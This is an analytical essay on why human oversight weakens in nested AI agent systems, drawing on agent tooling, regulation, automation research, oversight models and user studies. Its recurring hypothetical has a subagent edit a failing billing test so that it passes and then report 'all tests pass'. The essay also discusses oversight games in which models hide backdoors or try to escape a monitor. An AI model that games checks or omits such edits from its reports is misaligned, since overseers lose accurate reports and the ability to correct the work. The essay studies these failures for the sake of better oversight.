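# Limits of human oversight in nested and multi-layer AI agent systems

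## The layers of an agent system and what overseeing them requires

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. Developers now often stack agents, so that one agent splits a job into parts and instructs other agents, which do the work and report back. In some set-ups, a further program rewrites the instructions that all the agents run on. A system is nested when at least one automated layer directs, checks or rewrites another, and a person oversees the top layer.

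*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's actions. With a chatbot, this mostly means reading and judging its answers. In a nested system, most of the work happens in exchanges between agents, which nobody has to read. How much the person at the top can still see, understand and correct depends partly on how the software passes information up and partly on human attention, two factors that are easy to confuse.

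### How the layers stack up

In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, compared the stack to the layers of an onion on the podcast No Priors. The language model comes first, then the agent, then what he calls "claws", then several claws at once, then instructions to them, then "optimization over the instructions". He said people take each layer for granted once it works well enough, and their attention moves to the next one out. He described this with some excitement and also called it "a little too much".

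The innermost layer, the language model, takes in text and returns text, which has no effect unless someone acts on it. The agent adds tools and the loop, so mistakes have effects, such as a deleted file or a sent message. It also leaves a trace, the stored record of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to subagents (agents that it starts and instructs) and combines what they return.

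Claws are agents that keep running when nobody is talking to them. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Karpathy describes claws as a new layer on top of agents that takes orchestration, scheduling and persistence further. The software developer Simon Willison adds that claws generally run on a person's own hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and can schedule tasks for themselves. Karpathy's own claw runs the lights, heating and security camera at home and reports by text message. It has no access to email or calendar because Karpathy was "still a little bit suspicious".

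Unlike the other layers, the outer two do none of the work. Standing instructions are text that shapes an agent's behaviour across many tasks: system prompts, rule files and saved skills. Karpathy's example is a file called program.md, which tells an agent how to run machine-learning experiments by itself. In one overnight run, the agent found better settings for a small training project that Karpathy, with two decades of practice, had already tuned by hand. An instruction optimiser is a program that rewrites standing instructions to raise a score. It can therefore change what the person has in effect asked for, whereas the orchestrator and the claws put more reports between the person and the work.

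Karpathy treats the person's absence as a goal, arguing that to get the most from these tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". But he adds that someone must be able to measure the result objectively: "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it." This condition holds for a program's running speed, but much less clearly for whether the program does what its owner wanted.

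### What passes between the layers

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists what goes into it: the subagent's own system prompt, the project's rule files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, any preloaded skills, and a task message. The context does not include the conversation between the person and the main agent, or the files the main agent has read. The main agent writes the task message, even when the person requires a particular subagent by name. A request such as "leave the tests alone", typed halfway through a conversation, therefore reaches the subagent only if the main agent repeats it. Putting the request in a rule file is safer, although two built-in subagents, which search code and gather material for plans, skip the rule files to save time and money.

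According to Anthropic's developer guide, a subagent passes only its final message back up to its parent, while its tool calls and their results stay in its own working text. Subagents can start subagents of their own, down to five levels below the main conversation. A finding from the fifth level therefore goes through five final messages before the main agent writes a sixth for the person.

OpenAI's *Subagents* also recommends that subagents in Codex, the company's coding agent, return summaries instead of raw output, and Willison (2026) listed seven coding tools that supported the pattern as of March 2026. OpenAI's reasons are "context pollution", where useful information gets buried under logs and notes, and "context rot", where a model's performance drops as its working text fills with less relevant material. These are good engineering reasons, but they concern what the main agent needs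 to keep working well, not what a person needs to check the work.

Ordinary software bugs can also make reports wrong. Claude Code had two, now fixed, that nobody would have suspected from the wording of a report. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.211, the main agent sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished, and that before version 2.1.199, a subagent cut off by a server error could return the error text as if it were a finding.

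For larger jobs, Claude Code moves the plan from the orchestrating agent into a script. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* calls this a "dynamic workflow". The main agent writes the script, which starts the subagents and stores their results in variables, so only the final answer enters the main agent's context. A run can start up to 1,000 agents, by default no more than 16 at a time. The user can usually read and approve the script before it runs, and can pause or stop the run, but cannot give it new instructions partway through. Anthropic advises users who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow.

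A short sample script from Anthropic shows how easily an unchecked file can go unreported. The script starts one subagent per file to look for missing login checks. If a subagent fails permanently, its result comes back empty, and the script's last line discards empty results. The main agent then receives a list with no entry for the unchecked file. The progress view would show the stalled attempts, but someone reading only the list would have to know how many files went in to notice that one was missing.

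### A billing fault

In a hypothetical case, a company charges customers twice for part of the month when they switch plans, and a person asks an orchestrator to fix it. The orchestrator starts three subagents, and the search subagent finds the function that calculates the charge. The repair subagent rewrites it correctly for customers who move to a more expensive plan but incorrectly for those who move to a cheaper one. The test subagent runs the test suite, and one test fails because the new code charges 35 euros to a customer who moves to the cheaper plan mid-month and should owe exactly 20. Because its task is to get the suite passing, the test subagent edits the test to accept any amount above zero. It then reports "all tests pass" to the orchestrator, which tells the person that the agents have fixed the double charge and that all tests pass.

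The claim about the tests is true, and the person can still end up with a false belief about the billing even if every layer reports the test run truthfully. The crucial fact that the test had changed was lost as the report passed up through the layers, and nothing in the message gives the person a reason to look for it.

A single agent could also weaken a test, but the edit would appear in the conversation the person already has open. With an orchestrator, the edit appears in a subagent's working text, which the person has to think to open. The outer layers can make oversight harder still. For example, an optimiser might add the line "a task is finished when the whole suite passes" to the rule file because that line raised the share of tasks agents completed. The test subagent might then weaken a test because of a rule the person may never have read.

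Passing a test suite is a very common criterion for deciding that an agent's work is finished. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The job covered about 750,000 lines in eleven days. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewing agents per file, and a loop then kept making fixes until the build and the test suite ran clean. In the end, 99.8% of the existing suite passed. A run of that size depends heavily on the tests still checking what they checked at the start, though nothing suggests that any agent tampered with them in this case. People also rely on tests when judging code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, and treated an agent's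 plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### Seeing and supervising

A system's transparency and supervisability affect whether the person could have caught the weakened test. Transparency is how well a person can find out what a system did and why. Supervisability is how well a person can notice a fault and change the outcome in the time available.

Claude Code's workflows are fairly transparent. In the progress view, a person can open any agent in a run and read its full prompt, its result and its recent tool calls, including each call's input and the start of its output. A person who opened the test subagent would have a decent chance of seeing the edit. Supervising a whole run is harder because it can include so many agents. At one minute per agent, a full run of 1,000 would take nearly seventeen hours to read. The billing case has only three agents, so time is no obstacle,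 but the person still needs a reason to open the test subagent and question the edited file.

A person can also gain some control without seeing more. In Claude Code, one can attach a check that runs before a subagent's tool call and can block it. Anthropic gives the example of a subagent that may read a database but not write to it. A similar check on the test folder would have stopped the edit without anyone reading a trace, but someone has to foresee the fault to set up such a check. Permission requests are a less demanding safeguard. When a background subagent attempts something that needs approval, the request appears in the person's own session with the subagent's name on it. However, if the person has already allowed file edits, an edit to a test raises no request, and people who face many requests tend to stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

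It helps to divide oversight into parts, because a system can support one of them well and another hardly at all.

- **Setting the task.** The person decides what counts as done and what is off limits. Here that could have meant naming the correct charge for both kinds of switch and forbidding changes to existing tests.
- **Watching.** The person follows the run closely enough to notice trouble while there is still time to act on it.
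- **Diagnosing.** Something has gone wrong, perhaps because customers on the cheaper plan complain, and the person has to work out which agent caused it and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The complaint points to the repair subagent's code; why nobody caught the error is a question about the test subagent.
- **Intervening.** The person stops a run, corrects an instruction, or rejects or reverses a result.
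- **Reviewing afterwards.** The person checks the finished work before relying on it, for instance by reading every changed line, test files included.

Layers most visibly change how a person watches the work. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running several software projects alone. At first Groth carried information between agents by hand, pasting bug reports from one conversation into another and trying to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. Then each project got an orchestrator, which does no building itself and is Groth's main point of contact. Each piece of work got a title with a coloured dot: green for a change ready for a decision, yellow for a question, red for work that was stuck. A sidebar that takes two seconds to read has clear appeal, but this one would have shown the billing repair as green. Groth has since dropped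 the dots and still describes himself as the bottleneck.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, is a useful checklist because it sets out what an overseer must be able to do instead of merely asking for a human in the loop. Providers (the firms that develop a system or place it on the market) must supply the system to deployers (the organisations that use it) in a way that lets its overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases paragraph 4 from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, with the billing case alongside.

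| Article 14(4): the overseer can | Part of oversight | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Watching, diagnosing | Know that agents sometimes edit tests to make them pass, and notice when one does |
| (b) stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | Watching, reviewing | Treat "all tests pass" as a claim to check |
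| (c) correctly interpret its output | Reviewing | Know that the sentence describes the tests as they stand after the run |
| (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervening, reviewing | Reject the change, or undo it later |
| (e) intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Intervening | Halt all the agents without leaving the billing code half rewritten |

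The list barely covers setting the task, apart from the choice in (d) not to use the system at all. The wording also treats "the system" as a single thing whose output a person can interpret, but a nested system produces many outputs, most of them addressed to other agents.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related objection, arguing that the duties in Article 14(4) presuppose that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. Someone has to specify the triggers for an automatic kill-switch in advance, which is difficult when the agent works in situations that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. At least for software, the objection about following behaviour in real time seems to me stronger than the one about halting and reversing actions.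 Code under version control has clear earlier states, and Claude Code has keys to pause and stop a run, although some agents' processes can keep running after the first stop signal. But restoring the old code does not recall wrong invoices that the company has already sent.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the rules, which they read as not obliging deployers to put providers' oversight measures into practice. Providers have to design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, and deployers have to assign competent people with the necessary authority.

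These requirements have limited legal reach for now. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that repairs billing code would probably not be high-risk. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed it. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release on its adoption of the regulation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*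 confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

### Three findings from older automation research

The automation bias in point (b) comes from a much older literature on cockpits, power plants and control rooms, and three of its findings matter for agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with tiring monitoring and the tasks designers could not automate, while removing the daily practice that maintained the operator's skill. Operators of automated plants therefore need more training than before, to prepare them for rare but crucial interventions. Out-of-the-loop loss occurs when people watch a process instead of running it. They lose track of its state and perform worse when they suddenly have to take over. Automation bias is the tendency to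 favour an automated aid's suggestions over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the aid fails to flag (errors of omission). In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots had insisted in interviews that they would not.

Mitchell and colleagues apply all three to AI agents. Much of the evidence behind their position paper comes from chatbots, single coding agents and earlier kinds of automation, so applying its argument to nested systems is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. They add that the interaction of several model-driven roles, such as planners, executors and evaluators, can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. In the cockpit, a pilot's gauge takes its reading from the engine, whereas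 the person above an orchestrator reads a language model's account of what other language models did. The weakened test makes an error of omission more likely, since no warning ever appears. Evidence that training reduces such errors is mixed. In one line of work, training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, while training for student pilots did reduce omissions.

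## What formal models predict about supervision through layers

Research on pilots and plant operators helps explain why someone might miss the weakened test, but it gives no way to estimate how much worse the problem gets with more agents or layers. Four simple models provide such estimates. Roboticists devised the first to work out how many robots an operator could run, an economist devised the second to explain why firms stop growing, and the third is textbook probability. Only the fourth concerns language models, so applying the other three to nested systems is an extrapolation. Inputs such as "95% per hand-over" are illustrations, not measurements.

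### How many agents one person can run

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep working without letting any of them wait or drift. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going properly again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe fan-out as roughly one plus the ratio of the two:

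fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the person supervising it has time for five others while it works, so the fan-out is 6. In a mixed team, each agent's neglect time must be at least as long as the total attention the others need. If one of the six can run alone for only 10 minutes, one person can no longer supervise the team, because the other five need 20 minutes of attention.

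Six agents is the maximum, and at 4 minutes each they fill the person's whole 24-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. To stay below 70%, the person could supervise at most four agents.

The agents also have to stop one at a time. If all six stop together, the first gets help at once, the second waits 4 minutes and the last waits 20, for an average of 10. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

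fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 4 minutes reduces the fan-out from 6 to 3.5, and a wait of 10 minutes reduces it to about 2.4. When Cummings and Mitchell applied this to a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones, waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of the situation and did not realise that a drone needed them, rather than because of queues. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where operators handled only exceptions.

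Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study the queue with AI agents in place of drones. In their opening example, two coding agents pause at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the model, an agent can search old records for the missing detail, continue with work that does not depend on it, or ask the person, who answers at most one question per period. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy based on each task separately is optimal, because every answer delays the other tasks. Across 864 simulated cases, their policy, which estimates those delays pair by pair, reduced cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

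Better scheduling can therefore recover some capacity, at least for questions that agents raise. But the model assumes that every agent can identify what information it lacks and that every answer it gets is correct. The test subagent in the billing case would never have joined the queue, because it had no question to ask.

The weakest assumption behind fan-out is that the neglect time is known. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by leaving a simulated robot alone until it stopped making progress, but this consistently overestimated it. Users stepped in earlier, partly because they saw dead ends coming and partly because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can be closing in on its target quickly while heading into a cul-de-sac. An agent that gets one test after another to pass by weakening them also appears to be making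 progress. With software, the person often has no equivalent of a map that would show the dead end, so the measured neglect time may be the time until somebody notices the problem.

Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer as the number of robots grows. If interaction time rises from 4 minutes to 5, the fan-out drops from 6 to 5, even without any waiting. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming as interaction, so time spent maintaining rule files should be included.

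An orchestrator appears to raise the limit on how many agents one person can run, because the person deals only with the orchestrator, however many subagents it has. By the formula, someone who can run six agents could also run six orchestrators with a hundred subagents each. That may be true for keeping the 600 subagents busy, but the formula doesn't show whether anyone would notice if forty of them went wrong.

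There is also a limit to how much the extra agents can speed up a job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing, to human effort. If a share *v* of a job needs fresh human thought and *N* agents split the rest, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ (*v* + (1 − *v*)/*N*). When a tenth of the job needs a person, ten agents make it about 5 times faster, a thousand make it 9.9 times faster, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times faster. The paper's simulations show what follows from these assumptions but do not test them. The paper also notes that people can get round the limit by using the extra agents on more routine jobs instead of trying to finish one job sooner.

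### What survives each hand-over

Handing the subagents over to an orchestrator saves attention but adds links to the chain. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If every hand-over keeps the same fraction *a*, then after *n* hand-overs the remaining control is

*a*ⁿ

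If each hand-over keeps 95% of the intent, about 81% of the original remains after four. A Claude Code run at its maximum depth has six hand-overs between the person and the lowest subagent, which would leave about 74%. The fraction kept includes losses in both directions, because instructions lose detail on the way down and the information used to write the next instructions loses detail on the way up.

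Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. Bartlett noted that people might still feel sure they had passed on everything important. The figure of exactly 20 euros in the billing case disappeared in much the same way.

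Adding a layer can increase control if each manager then directs fewer people. Instructions reach a hundred workers in two hand-overs if each manager directs ten people, and in three if each directs five. If managers with ten people convey 90% of their intent at each hand-over and those with five convey 95%, the flatter organisation keeps 81% of the original intent and the deeper one about 86%. OpenAI's advice to use subagents against "context rot" rests on much the same trade-off, since a subagent adds a hand-over but leaves the working context less cluttered.

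Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulate what happens over time. A boss gives orders based on the available information, random noise garbles them slightly, and the worker's equally garbled reply becomes the basis for the next orders. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control stayed high for a while and then collapsed suddenly, at an unpredictable moment. By then the boss knew too little to ask the right questions. This suggests that control over an agent that runs for weeks could collapse in a similar way, but the researchers acknowledge that the model proves nothing, and the result depends heavily on one modelling choice. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the requests, and control did not collapse. They considered this unrealistic, and the collapse appeared when they made the answers worsen faster than the requests.

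Williamson's weakest assumption is that losses only add up. Calvo and Wellisz disputed this early on, arguing that the height of a hierarchy doesn't limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a later mathematical refutation of that argument, which would be hard to apply to AI agents anyway. It relies on incentives, and a subagent with a fresh context is unlikely to respond to the chance of an inspection as an employee would. The argument also doesn't address losses from honest misunderstandings.

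A more promising reply is that layers can correct errors as well as introduce them, though to do so a layer needs some source of facts other than the message it is checking. A reviewing subagent can restore the 20 euros if it can open the person's request and the old version of the test, but not if it receives only the sentence "all tests pass". Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this reply too, arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That seems right for people in a chain who hear only the person before them, but it is much less convincing for agents that share a code repository.

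The reviewer must also repair more than it damages. Suppose a hand-over loses 5% of the intent, and a reviewer restores three-fifths of that loss but corrupts 1% of what was still right. Each hand-over then keeps about 97% of the intent instead of 95%, and four hand-overs in a row keep about 89% instead of 81%. If the reviewer corrupts more than about 3% of what was still right, the chain would preserve more of the intent without a reviewer.

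Adding reviewers helps most when they miss different faults. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warn that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor, so that failures at the supervisory layer become correlated. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but tests of manager agents can begin to measure how large the overlap is in practice. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated remedies such as dual hierarchies and mentoring in human organisations with 3 to 11 levels. A rough equivalent of a dual hierarchy in an agent system would be to send the person the raw list of changed files without passing it through the orchestrator.

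### What reading a sample catches

Someone with that list may still not have time to read all of it. Suppose a fault leaves *k* signs in the output and the person reads a randomly chosen share *s*. The chance of missing any one sign is 1 − *s*. If the signs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

Reading 10% of the output gives a 41% chance of catching a fault that leaves five signs, but only a 10% chance if it leaves one. A fault would need to leave 29 signs for the same amount of reading to give a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling therefore suits mistakes that recur throughout a job, such as a wrong currency in every invoice template, but is likely to miss one edited line in a test file. It also takes time, since checking 100 agents from a run of 1,000 at one minute each takes an hour and forty minutes.

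The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every sign they see. If they recognise only half the signs on the page, the 41% falls to about 23%. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving actions and repeatedly asking an AI for fixes while paying attention only to whether the final result worked. They could recognise well under half of the signs they see.

The assumption of independence fails most easily. If all five signs are in the working text of one subagent, and the person opens one subagent in ten, the person sees either all of them or none, so the chance of seeing any is back to 10%.

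A summary written by the overseen system can make faults harder to catch, because a single omission can remove every sign of a fault. If the summary mentions the fault one time in five, someone who reads all of it has at most a 20% chance of catching the fault, about half the chance from reading a random tenth of the raw output. Rereading the summary doesn't improve that chance. The omission can happen without deception, since an agent that treats the edited test as a routine step towards a passing suite will probably leave it out of the summary.

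The sample is more useful if it comes from records that ordinary software writes, such as version control's list of changed lines, and if it is selected at random rather than by an agent. In a run as small as the billing repair, the person can read every changed line, so no sampling is needed.

### Chains of overseers

An overseer who cannot recognise a fault will not catch it by reading more, and such failures become more likely as agents become more capable than the people and models that check them. In one proposal, a trusted weaker model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would work.

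They treat each check as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both receive Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings determines the odds. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

A Guard wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They assume that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model has mastered the game.

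The experiments tested language models from early 2025 or earlier on four games. The last column of the table gives the estimated success of oversight with the best number of steps when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Who the Guard is | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among the players and eliminates them | Five villagers, who vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
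| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | A judge who cannot see the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw that passes the tests but gives a wrong output for one chosen input | A reviewer of the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | A monitor, with a third model narrating what happens | 9.4% |

Debate looks best by far, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is closest to the billing case because the code passes its tests but is wrong for some inputs. More capable Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked; the working backdoors were no harder to spot.

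The best number of steps depends on two opposing effects. Adding steps narrows the gap at each check, but every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply. When skill at the game rises point for point with general ability on both sides, Engels and colleagues' formula for the whole chain is

[1 + 10^((*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*) ÷ 400)]⁻ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of steps, *G* is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and *D* is that Houdini's lead over the first Guard in the game itself. In a game that favours Guards by 400 points at equal ability (*D* − *G* = −400), with a general gap of 800, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 32% with three and 33% with four, after which the chance declines. Nesting helps a good deal, but even with four steps oversight fails about two times in three.

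Without that built-in advantage, nesting makes oversight less likely to succeed. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability and the ability gap is 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in such an even game, and their numerical results suggest the same when the Houdini has the advantage. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, and the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but one step was best for large gaps.

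The assumption most likely to fail is that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks and multiplied their success rates to get the rate for a chain. If the steps are dependent, a chain could succeed more often than the product implies because the guards share strengths, or less often because an early fault too small to count as a failure makes every later check easier to pass. The table's figures for a 400-point gap are also extrapolated along straight lines, since the tested models ranged only from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points.

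A nested agent system also differs from such a chain in two ways. Engels and colleagues instructed their Houdinis to deceive, but nobody instructed the test subagent to hide anything. When an orchestrator is at least as capable as its subagents, the widest capability gap may be between the orchestrator and the person overseeing it.

### Why compilers are safe to ignore

Programmers rely on many layers and ignore nearly all of them, so the danger of layers may seem overstated here. Someone who writes in Python does not read the machine instructions the processor runs or inspect its circuits. Karpathy's onion, in which people take each layer for granted once it works well enough, could describe the next stage of the same process. Checking what subagents do may soon seem as old-fashioned as reading the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code.

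The objection is right that depth alone does little harm. In Williamson's terms, ten layers that each preserve 99.999% of the intent together preserve 99.99% of it. This leaves the question of how a compiler gets so close to 100%.

The main reason is that a programming language's definition settles what a program must do, so a compiler's output is right or wrong regardless of what the programmer intended. Compilers often rewrite a program heavily to make it faster, but they are supposed to preserve its defined behaviour. An instruction optimiser has no such restriction, because it only has to raise a score. Also, no definition settles what "fix the double charge" requires for a customer who moves to a cheaper plan.

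Compilers have bugs, but the same input normally produces the same output, so a person who runs into a bug can reproduce and report it. Once the developers fix it, everyone who uses that compiler benefits, so thousands of users in effect check the compiler for one another. An agent's mistake may depend on the wording of one request and the state of one repository, and it may not recur on a second run, so somebody else is much less likely to have already found it.

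More reliable models would weaken this second contrast, but they would not supply a missing definition of the right outcome. Some agent work already has something close to one. When Sumner's agents translated Bun into another programming language, the old program showed what the new one should do, at least for the behavior the test suite covered. Ignoring the intermediate layers is far more reasonable there than when nobody has defined the right outcome.

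### Watching the work or checking the result

Mathematics is a stronger example than the Bun translation, because a proof can be checked completely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how 10,000 agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Whether smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in this way had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The agents took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). No person could have supervised them by watching, because looking at each agent once, for one minute, would take about 167 hours, nearly twice as long as the run.

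OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step rather than a sample. Nobody had to watch the agents work to know that the proof was right. The check does not depend on how many layers the agents worked in or how accurately they reported to one another. If a subagent had passed off a false step as proved, the formal proof would have failed the check. The checker can also be a far simpler program than the model that found the proof.

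Lean confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as stated, but people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it to check that they match the prize problem, for example in what they assume about outside forces acting on the fluid. A weakened theorem would be the equivalent of the weakened test. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, and it stays the same length whether ten agents or ten thousand work on the proof.

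Checking the result doesn't cover what the agents did to produce it. Quanta Magazine calls the result "not without controversy", and a proof checker can't determine where the agents' ideas came from or who deserves the credit. This limitation matters more for agents that act in the world. Agents can produce a correct program but delete a database or send customers the wrong email in the process, so permissions and limits on actions remain necessary even when the final check is perfect.

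A test suite also checks the result by computer, but it covers only the cases that someone thought to write down, and in the billing example the agents could edit it. The company could copy part of the mathematicians' arrangement by writing tests of the correct charges that no agent can edit, and running them on the finished code. The person would then have a short list of charges to read, and the 35-euro error would have shown up however many subagents had worked on the repair. The tests would still not cover a kind of switch that nobody thought to list.

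## Experiments with people who oversee agents

Several experiments have measured how often people reviewing an agent's work recognise its faults, and which interface changes help. In nearly all of them, one person reviews the work of one agent. They therefore test the last step of oversight in a nested system, where a person reads what the lower layers have reported and decides whether to believe it. Applying their results to the lower layers is an extrapolation.

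### What people miss in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three twelve-person studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The system is unusually open to inspection, because the user can edit the plan, watch the browser live, take it over, and read every action with an explanation and a screenshot.

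In the first study, employees of a large technology firm started three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

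Most of the aquarium errors came from a small assumption in an otherwise sensible calculation. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the log, which listed three items, but the cart held only two.

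Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website but was "just gonna trust it", and another thought five of the six recipes were "probably good enough". The researchers chose tasks on which Magentic-UI sometimes failed, so the ten-in-twelve figure does not indicate how often agents fail in general. It does show that most of the errors in a task can go uncorrected even when users have a detailed trace and corresponding controls. Participants described the trace as verbose and repetitive, and one found it hard to go back after missing the relevant point.

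### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

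Lack of effort explains few of the unfixed defects, since people did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. They examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and understood that evidence in 30. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases, and fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was from 65 to 40, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code rather than examining a task-specific risk.

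In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and the defect made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the example or testing with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, since the balance should then be zero. Participants resolved this defect 75% of the time but the hardest one only 8%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

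People had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Better Python programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

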